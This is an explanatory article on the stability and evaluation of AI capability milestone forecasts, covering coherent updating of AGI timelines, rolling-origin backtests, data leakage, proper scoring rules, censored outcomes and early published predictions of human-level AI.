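# Stability of AI capability milestone forecasts across different forecast origins

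## Forecast dates, revisions and what stability means

An artificial intelligence (AI) capability forecast gives a date, or a probability distribution over dates, by which AI systems will reach a defined milestone, such as achieving a given test score, taking over a company's programming, or matching human experts at all intellectual work. These forecasts come from surveys of researchers, online forecasting platforms, fitted trends and individuals. Many forecasters make new forecasts every few months or years, and their dates change.

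In January 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had 2027 as his median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A year later his median was December 2030, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a record kept by the AI Futures Project, the group he works with. In April 2026 the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved it about a year and a half earlier. On 10 November 2026 Kokotajlo and five co-authors gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The forecast had moved more than three years later in twelve months, then much of the way back in the next ten. Whether these revisions reflect poor forecasting depends on what the forecaster learned in between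 and on the mathematical rules for how probabilities may change.

### Basic terms

The forecast origin is the date on which someone makes a forecast, and it limits the evidence the forecast can use. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) explains that a fair test of a method on past data uses only what forecasters knew at each origin. A milestone is a defined capability, and the forecast estimates when it will first be achieved. Lead time is the gap between the origin and the date being forecast. The median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone will have been reached. A revision is the change in a forecast of the same milestone from one origin to the next. If 2027 means mid-2027, Kokotajlo's lead time was about two and a half years in January 2025 and nearly five in January 2026, and the revision between them was about three and a half years.

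Forecasters usually report medians because someone who thinks AGI might never arrive has no finite mean date, as *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out, but can still have a median. Some people instead quote the mode, the single most likely year, which is often earlier. Confusing the two can make a forecast seem to have changed when it hasn't. *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, followed a modal timeline, while his own median by then was 2028. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers later compared the old mode with a new median and so overstated the change.

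Forecasters can also change what they are forecasting. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made their dates conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. A forecaster who had previously allowed for a slowdown would report an earlier date after that change, even without learning anything new about AI.

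### Two kinds of target

Some forecasts predict when AI will reach a given level of capability, while others predict the level it will reach by a given date, such as the best score on a particular test at the end of next year. Converting between the two requires a growth rate.

A much-used example is the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of one hour and the milestone is 64 hours. Reaching the milestone takes six doublings, so the wait is six times the doubling time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. These rates give waits of 2.2, 3.0 and 3.4 years. All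 three start from the same measured time horizon, so changing only the assumed rate can move the forecast date by more than a year.

The conversion also skews the uncertainty. Guesses of one, two and three doublings a year are evenly spaced, but the six doublings would then take six, three and two years. Compared with the middle guess, the slow one delays the date by three years, while the fast one brings it forward by only one. This is one reason distributions over arrival dates tend to have a long late tail.

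Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, made the same conversion for a whole scenario. They compared *AI 2027*'s forecasts for 2025 with actual results and estimated that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. If the pace stayed constant, an event forecast for 24 months after the scenario's start would come after 37 months at the lower estimate and 32 at the higher. They expected the pace to change, however, because slower growth in computing power and staff would reduce it, while automated research would increase it.

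### What coherence requires

Let T be the date on which the milestone arrives, t some fixed calendar date, and P_o the forecaster's probability at origin o. E_o is the average the forecaster expects at that origin, taken over everything they might learn before the next one. Coherent updating requires

P_o(T ≤ t) = E_o[P_o+1(T ≤ t)].

A forecaster's probability today that AGI arrives by the end of 2030 must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold tomorrow. If it were lower, they would already have reason to raise it.

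The rule requires the expected revision to be zero, but upward and downward revisions need not be equally likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has treated steady movement in one direction as a sign of bad reasoning. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Gregory Lewis, 2023) responds with an election example. A forecaster gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election. Good news for Macron, which is more likely than bad news if he is the favourite, would raise the forecast to 63%, and bad news would lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the expected forecast stays at 60%, but the next revision has a two-in-three chance of being upward. Such a forecaster should usually see a run of small rises.

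The rule does forbid a forecaster from expecting a large gain. If they give an event a 10% probability, the chance that they will ever raise it to 50% or more is at most 20%, because a 20% chance of reaching 50% already accounts for the full 10%. This also limits how the median can move, provided the forecaster publishes the rest of the distribution. In August 2026, Eli Lifland's median for Automated Coder was January 2030, with a 10th percentile of June 2027 and a 90th of October 2070. Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI to code. If Lifland's forecasts were coherent, the chance that he would ever move his median to June 2027 or earlier was at most 20%.

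Medians do not obey the averaging rule. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that a milestone arrives in 2030 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2050, and will learn next year which is right. The median today is 2030. Next year it will be 2030 with probability 60% and 2050 with probability 40%, an average of 2038. The forecaster can therefore expect the median to move eight years later on average, even though today's forecast contains no mistake. The probability of arrival by 2040 does obey the rule. It is 60% today, and next year it will be either 100% or 0%, with an average of 60%.

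### A milestone that stays fourteen years away

Mean dates, where they exist, do satisfy the rule, but they still drift later for as long as the milestone has not been reached. In the simplest case, the event has a constant hazard of 5% a year. The chance that it has not occurred after x years is e^(−0.05x), which falls to one half at x = ln 2/0.05, or about 14 years. Because the hazard never changes, the median wait is about 14 years at every origin until the event occurs.

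| Origin (start of year, event still to come) | Median date | Chance of arrival by the start of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | late 2039 | 50% |
| 2030 | late 2043 | 39% |
| 2035 | late 2048 | 22% |
| 2039 | late 2052 | 5% |

The forecaster in this table is coherent, although the forecasts would look wrong every time and always in the same direction. The table follows only the futures in which the event has not happened, so it omits the 18% chance, as of 2026, that the event would come within four years. Averaging over both outcomes, an 18% chance that the probability rises to 100% and an 82% chance that it falls to 39%, gives the original 50%. The mean date behaves the same way. Each year there is about a 95% chance that it moves one year later and a 5% chance that the event happens about nineteen years earlier than expected.

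The drift gets worse if the forecaster does not know the hazard. A forecaster who thinks it equally likely to be 10% or 2% a year again starts with a median wait of about 14 years. After ten uneventful years, the lower rate looks more than twice as likely as the higher, and the median wait has grown to 20 years. Tom Davidson used this kind of reasoning to forecast AGI in a report for Open Philanthropy, with a central estimate of about 8% for AGI by the end of 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* describes one version in which each calendar year since the Dartmouth Conference of 1956 counts as a failed trial, making 65 by 2021, and each failure lowers the estimated chance for the next year.

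If forecasts keep putting AGI a couple of decades away, that alone does not show that the forecasters made a mistake. It does count against forecasters who extrapolate a trend, because they believe each year's progress brings the milestone nearer, so their lead time should shrink from year to year. If it stays at 14 years, something has gone more slowly than they expected, and they should be able to say what.

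### Carlsmith's argument

Predictable revisions do not always show that a forecaster is incoherent, but Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on AI risk, thinks that many people's do, including his own. His essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) concerns the probability of catastrophe from AI rather than the date of a milestone, but the same coherence rule applies to both.

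Carlsmith noticed that people grew much more worried each time an impressive model came out, even when they had expected models to be that good by then. He imagines someone in 2023 who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If they saw such a system, they would put the chance of catastrophe at 50%; if GPT-6 turned out not to be scary smart, they would say 10%. Their overall estimate in 2023 should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But because the system is far off and hard to picture, they guess that seeing it would raise their estimate only to 20%, and they report 18% overall. When it arrives, they jump to 50%. The 18% was incoherent, because an 80% chance of later believing 50% already contributes 40 points to the overall estimate.

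His explanation is that people hold a belief in the abstract without feeling its force until they see the thing up close. His main example is his own 2021 forecast, which gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant advanced systems would arrive by then. Together these implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% once such systems existed. He realised he would be far more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate of catastrophe. He also grants exceptions. For example, a boatman who is 80% sure of a waterfall downstream, probably a small one, should expect his fear to rise slightly when no reassuring sign appears on the bank.

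A forecaster would make this error with dates by expecting next year's models to be on trend, seeing them arrive on trend, and shortening the timeline anyway. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the November 2026 revisions, which responded to a METR report that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their accelerating pace for some time, and that people were now correcting an earlier failure to update. Lifland and colleagues could answer that the report surprised them. They read it as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, and less than three months earlier even their most aggressive model run had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. That makes a large revision coherent, but it does not show that the earlier estimate was sensible, and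 Mowshowitz's main objection is to that estimate.

Carlsmith's evidence is mostly introspection. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) provides a statistical test. It adds up the squared changes in a forecaster's probability p and compares this total, called movement, with the fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is p(1 − p). For a coherent forecaster the two are equal on average. Someone waiting to see whether two coin tosses both come up heads starts at 25%. After a head and then a tail, the probability goes to 50% and then to zero, a movement of 5/16. Averaged over all four possible outcomes, movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty at the start. Among more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, movement was 20% higher than it should have been. Those forecasters also broke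 the rule, but by revising their forecasts too much rather than by becoming alarmed too late, as Carlsmith did.

The test needs probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if a forecaster reports only expected values, any sequence of them could come from rational updating, because nobody can tell whether a change is large without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. The same problem applies to a list of median dates, so we can't conclude from Kokotajlo's move from 2027 to 2030 and back that he updated badly unless we also have his full distributions.

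### Stability and accuracy

Forecasters in business and meteorology have their own reasons to want steady forecasts. *On Forecast Stability* (2023) calls the closeness of forecasts made at different origins for the same target "vertical stability", and recommends as much of it as possible without giving up too much accuracy. Pritularga and Kourentzes measure it by taking the standard deviation of all the forecasts made for each target date and averaging over targets. Other measures, which *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) reviews, count the large swings in a series or check whether successive revisions approach the outcome without oscillating. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites operations research in which changing plans was costly and the more stable of two equally accurate forecasts led to better results.

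A stable forecast is not necessarily accurate. Someone who answers "2045" at every origin gets a perfect score on Pritularga and Kourentzes's measure but may be decades out. The forecaster in the coin example moves from 25% to 50% to zero and could not have done better. Anticipating where the consensus will move is also weak evidence of accuracy. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the consensus is 90% and correctly calibrated, while a contrarian says 99% on all ten. On nine of them the consensus moves towards the contrarian, who looks prescient, but the penalty for missing the tenth outweighs the small gains on the other nine.

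These people differ in calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Events that a forecaster calls 80% likely should happen about 80% of the time, at both early and late forecast origins. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes. There are none yet for AGI, whose arrival date is known only to be later than today.

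## How forecasts are refitted and scored at many past dates

Many milestones smaller than AGI, such as a particular result on a particular test, already have known arrival dates. If a forecasting method consists of explicit rules, as fitted curves and computer models do, an analyst can apply the rules to the data available at some date before the milestone and compare the forecast with what happened. Repeating this from a series of past dates is called a rolling-origin test. Analysts can't rerun human judgment this way, so for surveys and individual forecasters they use the forecasts published at the time, which they can score with the same formulas.

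### The procedure

The classic treatment is Tashman's *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (2000). An out-of-sample test scores a method on data that played no part in fitting it. Tashman complained that researchers had argued about which data series and error measures to use without formally analysing how to run the tests, which made studies hard to replicate and compare. For a single series, Tashman recommended moving the origin forward, re-estimating the model's coefficients each time and using more than one test period. Applied to AI milestones, the procedure has seven steps:

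1. Choose the origins, for example the first day of every quarter from 2021 to 2025, before seeing any results.
2. Rebuild the data vintage for each origin, meaning the scores, dates and list of models as they stood on that day.
3. Freeze the model choices: the type of curve, the amount of past data it uses, and the rule for including AI systems.
4. Refit the model at each origin, using only that origin's vintage.
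5. Record the forecast, with its full probability distribution if the method produces one.
6. Score each forecast once the outcome is known.
7. Aggregate the scores by lead time, and compare them with those of a simple rule.

Testing from a single origin is quicker but unreliable. According to documentation from the R Project, which maintains the statistical language R, one outlier or sudden shift in the data can make a poor model beat a better one. Its example has 25 observations and eight origins, starting at the 15th observation, with forecasts one, two and three steps ahead from each. If the origins start at the 17th observation instead, the last ones have too few later observations to score every forecast, leaving eight one-step forecasts, seven two-step and six three-step. This shortage of longer-range forecasts is worse in AI data. A series that began in 2019 has many six-month forecasts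 to score by 2026 but hardly any five-year ones, so an average over all lead times mostly reflects the short ones.

### How much past data to use

At each origin, an analyst can fit the forecast to all the data so far, using an expanding window, or only to the most recent data, using a window of fixed length. An expanding window gives steadier estimates but responds slowly when the pace changes. For the doubling times that Greenblatt compared, a fixed one-year window would have given an estimate near the faster 2025 rate, while an expanding window would have averaged that rate with those of the slower years.

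Short windows have a large statistical cost. When a straight line is fitted to n evenly spaced points with independent errors of standard deviation σ, the standard error of the slope is

σ × √(12 / (n(n² − 1))).

Unless n is very small, halving the window makes the slope about 2.8 times less certain. A forecast from a short window may therefore swing widely between origins even if the true growth rate never changes. The window length is also a model choice, so the analyst has to fix it in step 3. Choosing the length that would have predicted 2025 best builds information about 2025 into the method.

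### Leakage

That mistake is a form of leakage, the use of information that nobody had at the forecast origin. Leakage makes a method look more accurate than it could have been in practice.

Later corrections to benchmarks can give a refitted forecast information that was not available at its origin. Benchmark owners repair faulty questions, rerun old models with better prompts, and replace estimated human task times with measured ones. A table downloaded today contains the corrected scores, whereas a forecaster in 2023 saw the uncorrected ones. Economists constantly face the same problem because statistical agencies revise employment and output figures. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a rule that carries over easily to AI. Each value is stored with the first and last dates on which it was current, and a test at a given origin may use the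 value only if the origin falls between those dates.

Ahmed also proposes running each test twice, once with the true vintages and once with today's values for the same periods. The difference in accuracy shows how much the corrected values help, but not the effect of other leaks. The design is useful, but Ahmed has so far run it only on artificial data, which can't show how much leakage matters in real forecasts.

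Corrections can also change whether a milestone counts as reached. Suppose the milestone is 80% on some test, and a model's first published score is 81%, but a correction six months later lowers it to 78%. The model reached the milestone by the first figure but not by the second. Ahmed scores forecasts separately against the first published value and the value 180 days later, and calls neither final.

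Choosing models in hindsight is a subtler source of leakage. A list of important models compiled in 2026 will favour those that turned out to matter. It may omit releases that looked just as promising in 2022 but led nowhere, which makes the trend look smoother than it did to forecasters at the time. A better rule would use only information available on the forecast date, such as including every model that had set a new highest published score.

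The choice of curve can also leak later results into early forecasts. If scores on a test rose slowly, then quickly, and levelled off near 95%, an analyst who knows this will naturally pick an S-shaped curve with a ceiling near 95%. That curve will forecast well from early origins, even though a straight line or an exponential may have fitted the early data equally well. Refitting the coefficients at each origin doesn't remove the problem, because the analyst chose the curve knowing the later scores. Ahmed's remedy is to make such choices on an earlier development period and fix them before the period used for scoring.

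Even carefully limiting the input to data available at each forecast date does not protect a test in which the forecaster is a pretrained AI model, because the model's training data may include the later results.

### Errors in the date

Let T be the date on which the milestone arrives, o the forecast origin and m the median date. The simplest score is the absolute error in years:

absolute error = |m − T|.

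Absolute error suits only forecasters who report medians, as Bosse (2025) shows in *Scoring rules in scoringutils*, a guide to forecast-scoring software. Bosse drew 1,000 values from a skewed distribution with a long upper tail. A forecaster who always predicted the exact mean of those values had an average absolute error of 34.5, while a rival whose forecasts were about ten units lower had an average error of 32.5. Under squared error, which suits means, the first forecaster scored better. Distributions over AI arrival dates usually have a long late tail too, so absolute error can make a forecaster who reports a mean date look worse than one who names an earlier date without good reason.

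A second score compares the forecast lead time with the actual one:

lead-time ratio = (m − o) / (T − o).

A ratio of 2 means the forecaster expected the wait to be twice as long as it was. Ratios of 2 and ½ are equally large errors in opposite directions, so the analyst averages the ratios with a geometric mean. This mean measures bias, and opposite errors cancel. To measure the typical size of the errors, the analyst averages the absolute values of the ratios' logarithms and converts the result back to a ratio.

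For example, a milestone might arrive in year 6 after forecasts made in years 0, 2 and 4 had median arrival dates of years 14, 10 and 7, respectively.

| Origin | Median date | Forecast lead time | Actual lead time | Error in years | Lead-time ratio | Error if the ratio had stayed at 2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | Year 14 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 2.33 | 8.0 |
| Year 2 | Year 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 5.3 |
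| Year 4 | Year 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.50 | 2.7 |

The mean error is 4.3 years and the geometric mean ratio is 1.91. Much of the fall in error from eight years to one comes from the event getting closer, so the fall overstates how much the forecaster learned. When a forecast is too late, its error equals the actual lead time multiplied by (ratio − 1), so the error shrinks as the lead time does. In the last column, the error falls by two-thirds even though the forecaster never improves and always expects the wait to be 2.33 times its actual length. The forecaster in the example did improve, but two years before the event they still expected the wait to be 1.5 times its actual length.

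Ratios have the opposite weakness. A forecast made one month before the event that predicts a three-month wait has a ratio of 3, which is worse than any in the table, even though it is off by only two months. It is best to report both measures, separately for each lead time.

### Scores for probabilities

Neither measure uses the forecaster's uncertainty. Let F(x) be the probability, at the forecast origin, that the milestone arrives by date x, and let y be 1 if it has arrived by then and 0 if not. The Brier score at that date is

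Brier score = (F(x) − y)².

Lower scores are better. Suppose each forecast in the example uses a constant yearly chance of arrival, chosen to match the median in the table. The forecast from year 0 then gives a 22% chance of arrival by year 5 and 39% by year 10. The milestone had not arrived by year 5, so the score for that date is 0.22², or about 0.05. It had arrived by year 10, so the score for that date is (0.39 − 1)², or about 0.37.

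The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If S(P, Q) is the expected penalty for reporting the distribution P while believing Q, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, state the condition as

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q.

Someone who believes 70% but reports either 85% or 55% can expect a Brier score 0.0225 worse than if they had reported 70%. The logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, is also proper, but its expected penalty is 0.072 for reporting 85% and 0.047 for reporting 55%. When it is applied to a distribution of dates, a single milestone reached at a time the forecaster thought almost impossible can outweigh all the others, and could decide the whole comparison if there are only a handful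 of milestones. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, which is a reason to choose the score before seeing the results.

A Brier score needs a date, and an analyst could pick a flattering one. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids this by adding up the Brier scores for all dates:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{T ≤ x})² dx,

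where 1{T ≤ x} is 1 if the milestone has arrived by x and 0 otherwise. The result is in years. For a forecaster who names one date with complete certainty, it equals the absolute error. The three forecasts in the example score 5.7, 3.0 and 0.96, below their absolute errors of 8, 4 and 1, because each gave some probability to an earlier arrival.

Many forecasters publish only a few percentiles. Pinball loss scores these one at a time. If q is the date by which the forecaster gives a probability τ of arrival, then

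pinball loss = 2(1 − τ)(q − T) if T ≤ q, and 2τ(T − q) if T > q.

For the median, pinball loss is the absolute error. For a 10th percentile, the loss is 1.8 for each year the event comes before the forecast and only 0.2 for each year it comes after, because a 10th percentile should usually be earlier than the event. With the event in year 6, the year-0 forecast's 10th percentile of year 2.1 has a loss of 0.8, and a 10th percentile of year 8 would have a loss of 3.6. The CRPS is the average pinball loss over all quantile levels τ from 0 to 1.

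Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecasters' intervals. The 80% intervals in the example run from year 2.1 to 46.5, from 3.2 to 28.6, and from 4.5 to 14.0. All of them contain year 6, when the event occurred, so coverage is 100%, but coverage does not penalize the first interval for being 44 years wide. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) proposed the interval score, which accounts for both width and coverage. An 80% interval's score is its width plus ten times the distance by which the event falls outside it, and lower scores are better. The interval from year 2.1 to 46.5 scores 44.4. An interval from year 8 to year 20 misses the event by two years but gets a better score of 12 + 20 = 32.

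A score means little without something to compare it with. Skill measures the improvement over a naive rule:

skill = 1 − (method's average score / naive rule's average score).

Suppose the naive rule is that the milestone is always ten years away. From years 0, 2 and 4 its medians are years 10, 12 and 14, and its errors are 4, 6 and 8 years, with a mean of 6. The forecaster's mean error of 4.3 years gives an overall skill of 0.28, but the skill at each origin is −1 in year 0, 0.33 in year 2 and 0.88 in year 4. The overall figure doesn't show that the forecaster's error was twice the naive rule's at the longest lead time. The naive rule also has to be a fair baseline. A method that extrapolates a trend should at least beat the assumption that last year's growth will continue.

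### Milestones that have not arrived

Leaving out censored milestones, which have no arrival date yet, makes progress look faster relative to the forecasts than it was, because it keeps the fast milestones and discards the slow ones. Suppose someone forecasts ten milestones, all with a median of year 5, and an analyst scores the forecasts in year 6. Five milestones arrived in year 3, and the other five will arrive in year 9. If the analyst scores only the five that have arrived, the forecasts look two years too late. But half of the ten had arrived by year 5, which matches the forecast median, and over all ten the forecasts were on average a year too early.

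The CRPS offers a way to keep them in. Since it is a sum of Brier scores for separate dates, the analyst can stop the sum at the date of the evaluation, C:

censored CRPS = ∫ from o to C of (F(x) − 1{T ≤ x})² dx.

For a milestone that hasn't arrived, the score is the integral of F(x)² over the dates that have already passed, so it penalises any probability the forecaster gave to arrival by those dates. Probabilities for later dates don't affect the score yet. Two forecasters who give the same probabilities up to 2026 get the same score, even if one expects AGI in 2035 and the other in 2300.

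The same cutoff has to apply to milestones that have arrived. Their outcomes are known for every later date, but if dates after C were scored, they would count only for milestones that arrived by C. Forecasters could then improve their expected scores by overstating the chance of arrival by those dates, so the score would no longer be proper. Ahmed similarly treats economic values that have not had time to mature as censored instead of filling them in with the latest download.

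Interim scores can still be very different from final ones. The year-0 forecaster has a median of year 14. If a rival has a median of year 3 and both assume a constant chance per year, then in year 5, before the milestone arrives, the year-0 forecaster has the better score, 0.09 against 1.0 (lower is better). If the milestone arrives in year 6 and the analyst scores both forecasts up to year 15, the rival has the better score, 1.7 against 3.4. Until a milestone arrives, the forecaster who expected it latest scores best, so a ranking of AGI forecasters by their scores so far may reverse when AGI arrives, even though nobody has made a mistake.

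When a forecast gives only a median date and the milestone has not yet arrived, the censored outcome still sets a minimum for the forecast's error. If a forecast made in 2020 had a median of 2024 and the milestone has not arrived by 2026, the forecast was at least two years too early, and its lead-time ratio is at most 4/6, or 0.67.

### Testing the revisions

Some tests need no outcome at all, because they ask whether a forecaster's revisions look like responses to new information. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed that if a forecast already contains everything known at the time, its next revision should have no correlation with earlier ones. The simplest version is a regression. If r₁, r₂ and so on are successive revisions of a forecast for the same target, the analyst fits

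r_k = a + b × r_(k−1) + error

and checks whether b is zero. A positive b means that revisions tend to continue in the same direction, as they do when forecasters absorb news slowly. Imagine news that justifies raising a probability by 12 points, and a forecaster who closes half the remaining gap at each origin. The revisions are 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, giving b = 0.5. Anyone who saw the first rise could have predicted the others. A negative b would point to overreaction followed by correction.

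Nordhaus applied such tests to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of the 51 showed a positive correlation. Earlier, *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) examined about 1,200 forecast adjustments made between 1978 and 1982 and also found that forecasters processed new information slowly. The pattern fits the idea that forecasters avoided large, rapid changes because they disliked appearing inconsistent. That motive could easily affect people who publish AGI dates under their own names, although economic forecasts from the 1980s cannot show that it does.

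For AI timelines, the regression works better on the probability of arrival by a fixed year than on median dates, because a coherent forecaster's median can drift steadily and the test would count that as a fault. The data need to include milestones that did arrive, so that their jumps to 100% balance the small declines in probability. The test also needs many revisions, because with ten the standard error of b is roughly 0.3 and only a strong correlation would stand out.

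For a single revision from p to p′, the gap between movement and the fall in uncertainty, which Augenblick and Rabin's test compares, simplifies to

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

For a coherent forecaster, the expected value of p′ is p, so the right-hand side averages zero. This holds for any pair of dates, whether or not the event has been settled, so analysts can apply the test to AGI forecasts now. The formula also shows that the test detects a tendency to drift back towards 50%. It cannot detect a problem in a revision that starts from exactly 50%.

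Too much movement suggests overreaction to news or neglect of prior evidence, and too little suggests underreaction or a bias towards confirming earlier beliefs. Besides human forecasters, Augenblick and Rabin examined an algorithm that estimated each baseball team's chance of winning as a game went on. Its estimates moved slightly too little for the amount by which their uncertainty fell. For prices on the betting exchange Betfair, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal once the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise. Automatic updating therefore doesn't guarantee coherence, and a rolling-origin test of an AI forecasting model could include the same check.

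A single forecaster will rarely provide enough data. If a coherent forecaster starts at 50% and the question is eventually settled, the chance of total movement above 2.69 is less than 5%. Each switch between 30% and 60% adds only 0.09, so a forecaster would need about thirty such revisions to pass that limit. For samples pooled from many forecasts, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take 300 revisions of ten percentage points. They also show that low movement in one series can never rule out rationality, since the forecaster may have received a long run of small, reassuring signals.

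A related test applies to forecasters who publish a mean date with a standard deviation. The expected sum of their squared revisions to the mean should equal the expected fall in variance. If the standard deviation shrinks from ten years to eight, the variance falls from 100 to 64, so the squared revisions should add up to about 36 on average, equivalent to one move of six years. Frequent six-year moves would be hard to justify if the standard deviation did not shrink.

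### Shared surprises

In the worked example, all three forecasts predicted too late a date for the same event, and the speedup in progress between years 4 and 6 contributed to all three errors. A rolling-origin test can produce dozens of forecasts whose errors come mostly from one unexpected change.

Forecasts whose periods overlap provide less information than the same number of independent forecasts. Suppose progress each year equals a known trend plus an independent surprise, and someone forecasts the capability level five years ahead. The error is the sum of five annual surprises. Forecasts made a year apart share four of them, so their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The correlation falls to 0.6 for forecasts two years apart and reaches zero at five years. The average error of ten such annual forecasts is therefore about as informative as the average error of 2.4 independent ones.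 Forecasting monthly instead would produce more forecasts but add almost no information, because they would cover nearly the same period.

Adding milestones provides less new evidence than it seems to, because a better training method may raise scores on many tests in the same few months. Tashman recommended that forecasting competitions use precisely described groups of series that are similar within each group and different between groups. For AI, that would mean scoring mathematics, programming and robotics separately instead of counting ten programming tests as ten successes.

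When two methods forecast from the same origins, unexpected events affect both scores, and part of that shared effect cancels out when the scores are subtracted. Comparisons between methods are therefore more reliable than absolute measures of accuracy. To estimate the remaining uncertainty, Ahmed resamples the score differences in six-month blocks, keeping results from the same dates together, to avoid treating neighbouring forecasts as independent. A four-year record of two-year forecasts contains only two periods that don't overlap, which is too few for any resampling method to estimate this uncertainty well.

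In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2012) makes the more basic objection that researchers have taken a test for comparing the accuracy of forecasts, which Diebold helped devise, and used it to compare models by having them "forecast" the past. Diebold prefers to compare models with simpler procedures that use the full sample. That is a strong argument when the question is which curve best describes AI progress, because holding back part of a short record wastes evidence. But full-sample fits don't show how wrong a method's forecasts would have been if published in 2022. To measure that, the analyst still has to refit the method using only the data available in 2022.

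### Trying many models

An analyst who tests many methods and reports the best one will overstate its accuracy, even if every test is free of leakage. Suppose twenty curves all have a true average error of four years, and the limited test record adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one year to each result. The best of the twenty will appear to have an error of about 2.1 years, and the best of 200 would appear to have an error of about 1.25 years. The bias is smaller when the curves are similar, because their scores rise and fall together, but its direction is the same.

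The standard protection is to choose the best-scoring variant on one set of forecast origins, score it on later ones, and publish the number of variants tried. Making real forecasts in advance is better still. Ahmed recommends time-stamping them before the data come out, which rules out both leakage and undisclosed model changes, but scoring them then means waiting for the milestones.

Kacper Saks, an engineer who builds trading systems, has tried to estimate the correction for forecasts already in print. In the self-published book *The Validation Crisis*, Saks (2026) adapts the deflated Sharpe ratio, which investors use to discount a trading strategy's past returns for the number of strategies tried before it. Saks predicted in advance that the method would widen the interval around one landmark AGI forecast by a factor of at least 2.3. The factor was 1.285, and Saks reported the prediction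 as a failure.

Others can't safely apply the 1.285 figure as a correction. Saks acknowledges that the financial formula assumes independent returns from a process that doesn't change over time, which is untrue of AI progress. Saks also acknowledges that forecasters rarely disclose how many variants they tried. Often nobody could count them. By Saks's count, Tom Davidson's model of how quickly AI might automate cognitive work has about seventy parameters, so someone could have adjusted more than two thousand different pairs. The size of the correction depends on how many of those adjustments count as separate attempts.

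## Published predictions of human-level AI, 1950 to 2012

Most early forecasts of human-level AI were single remarks in papers, books and interviews, and few came with a method that anyone could refit. In the best-known collection, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered 257 predictions made since 1950 from the literature for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, concluded that experts contradicted one another, tended to put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and made predictions similar to those of non-experts and to predictions that had already failed. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, later reexamined the data. It traced the reported similarity to non-experts to a spreadsheet error and argued that the reported similarity to failed predictions was a faulty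 inference.

### Turning statements into dates

Only 95 of the 257 predictions gave a time for the arrival of human-level AI. The others included philosophical arguments, such as the claim that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to one year, which the study calls a median. This was the midpoint of a range, the year with a stated 50% probability, or the middle expert's answer in a group. If someone gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, Armstrong used it unadjusted, since the two were about equally common. Converting phrases such as "within thirty years" to a single year required judgment.

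Few of the predictors stated a probability, so most of these figures are not strictly median dates. The midpoint rule can also produce odd results. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1977 that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years", a range whose midpoint is 252.5 years.

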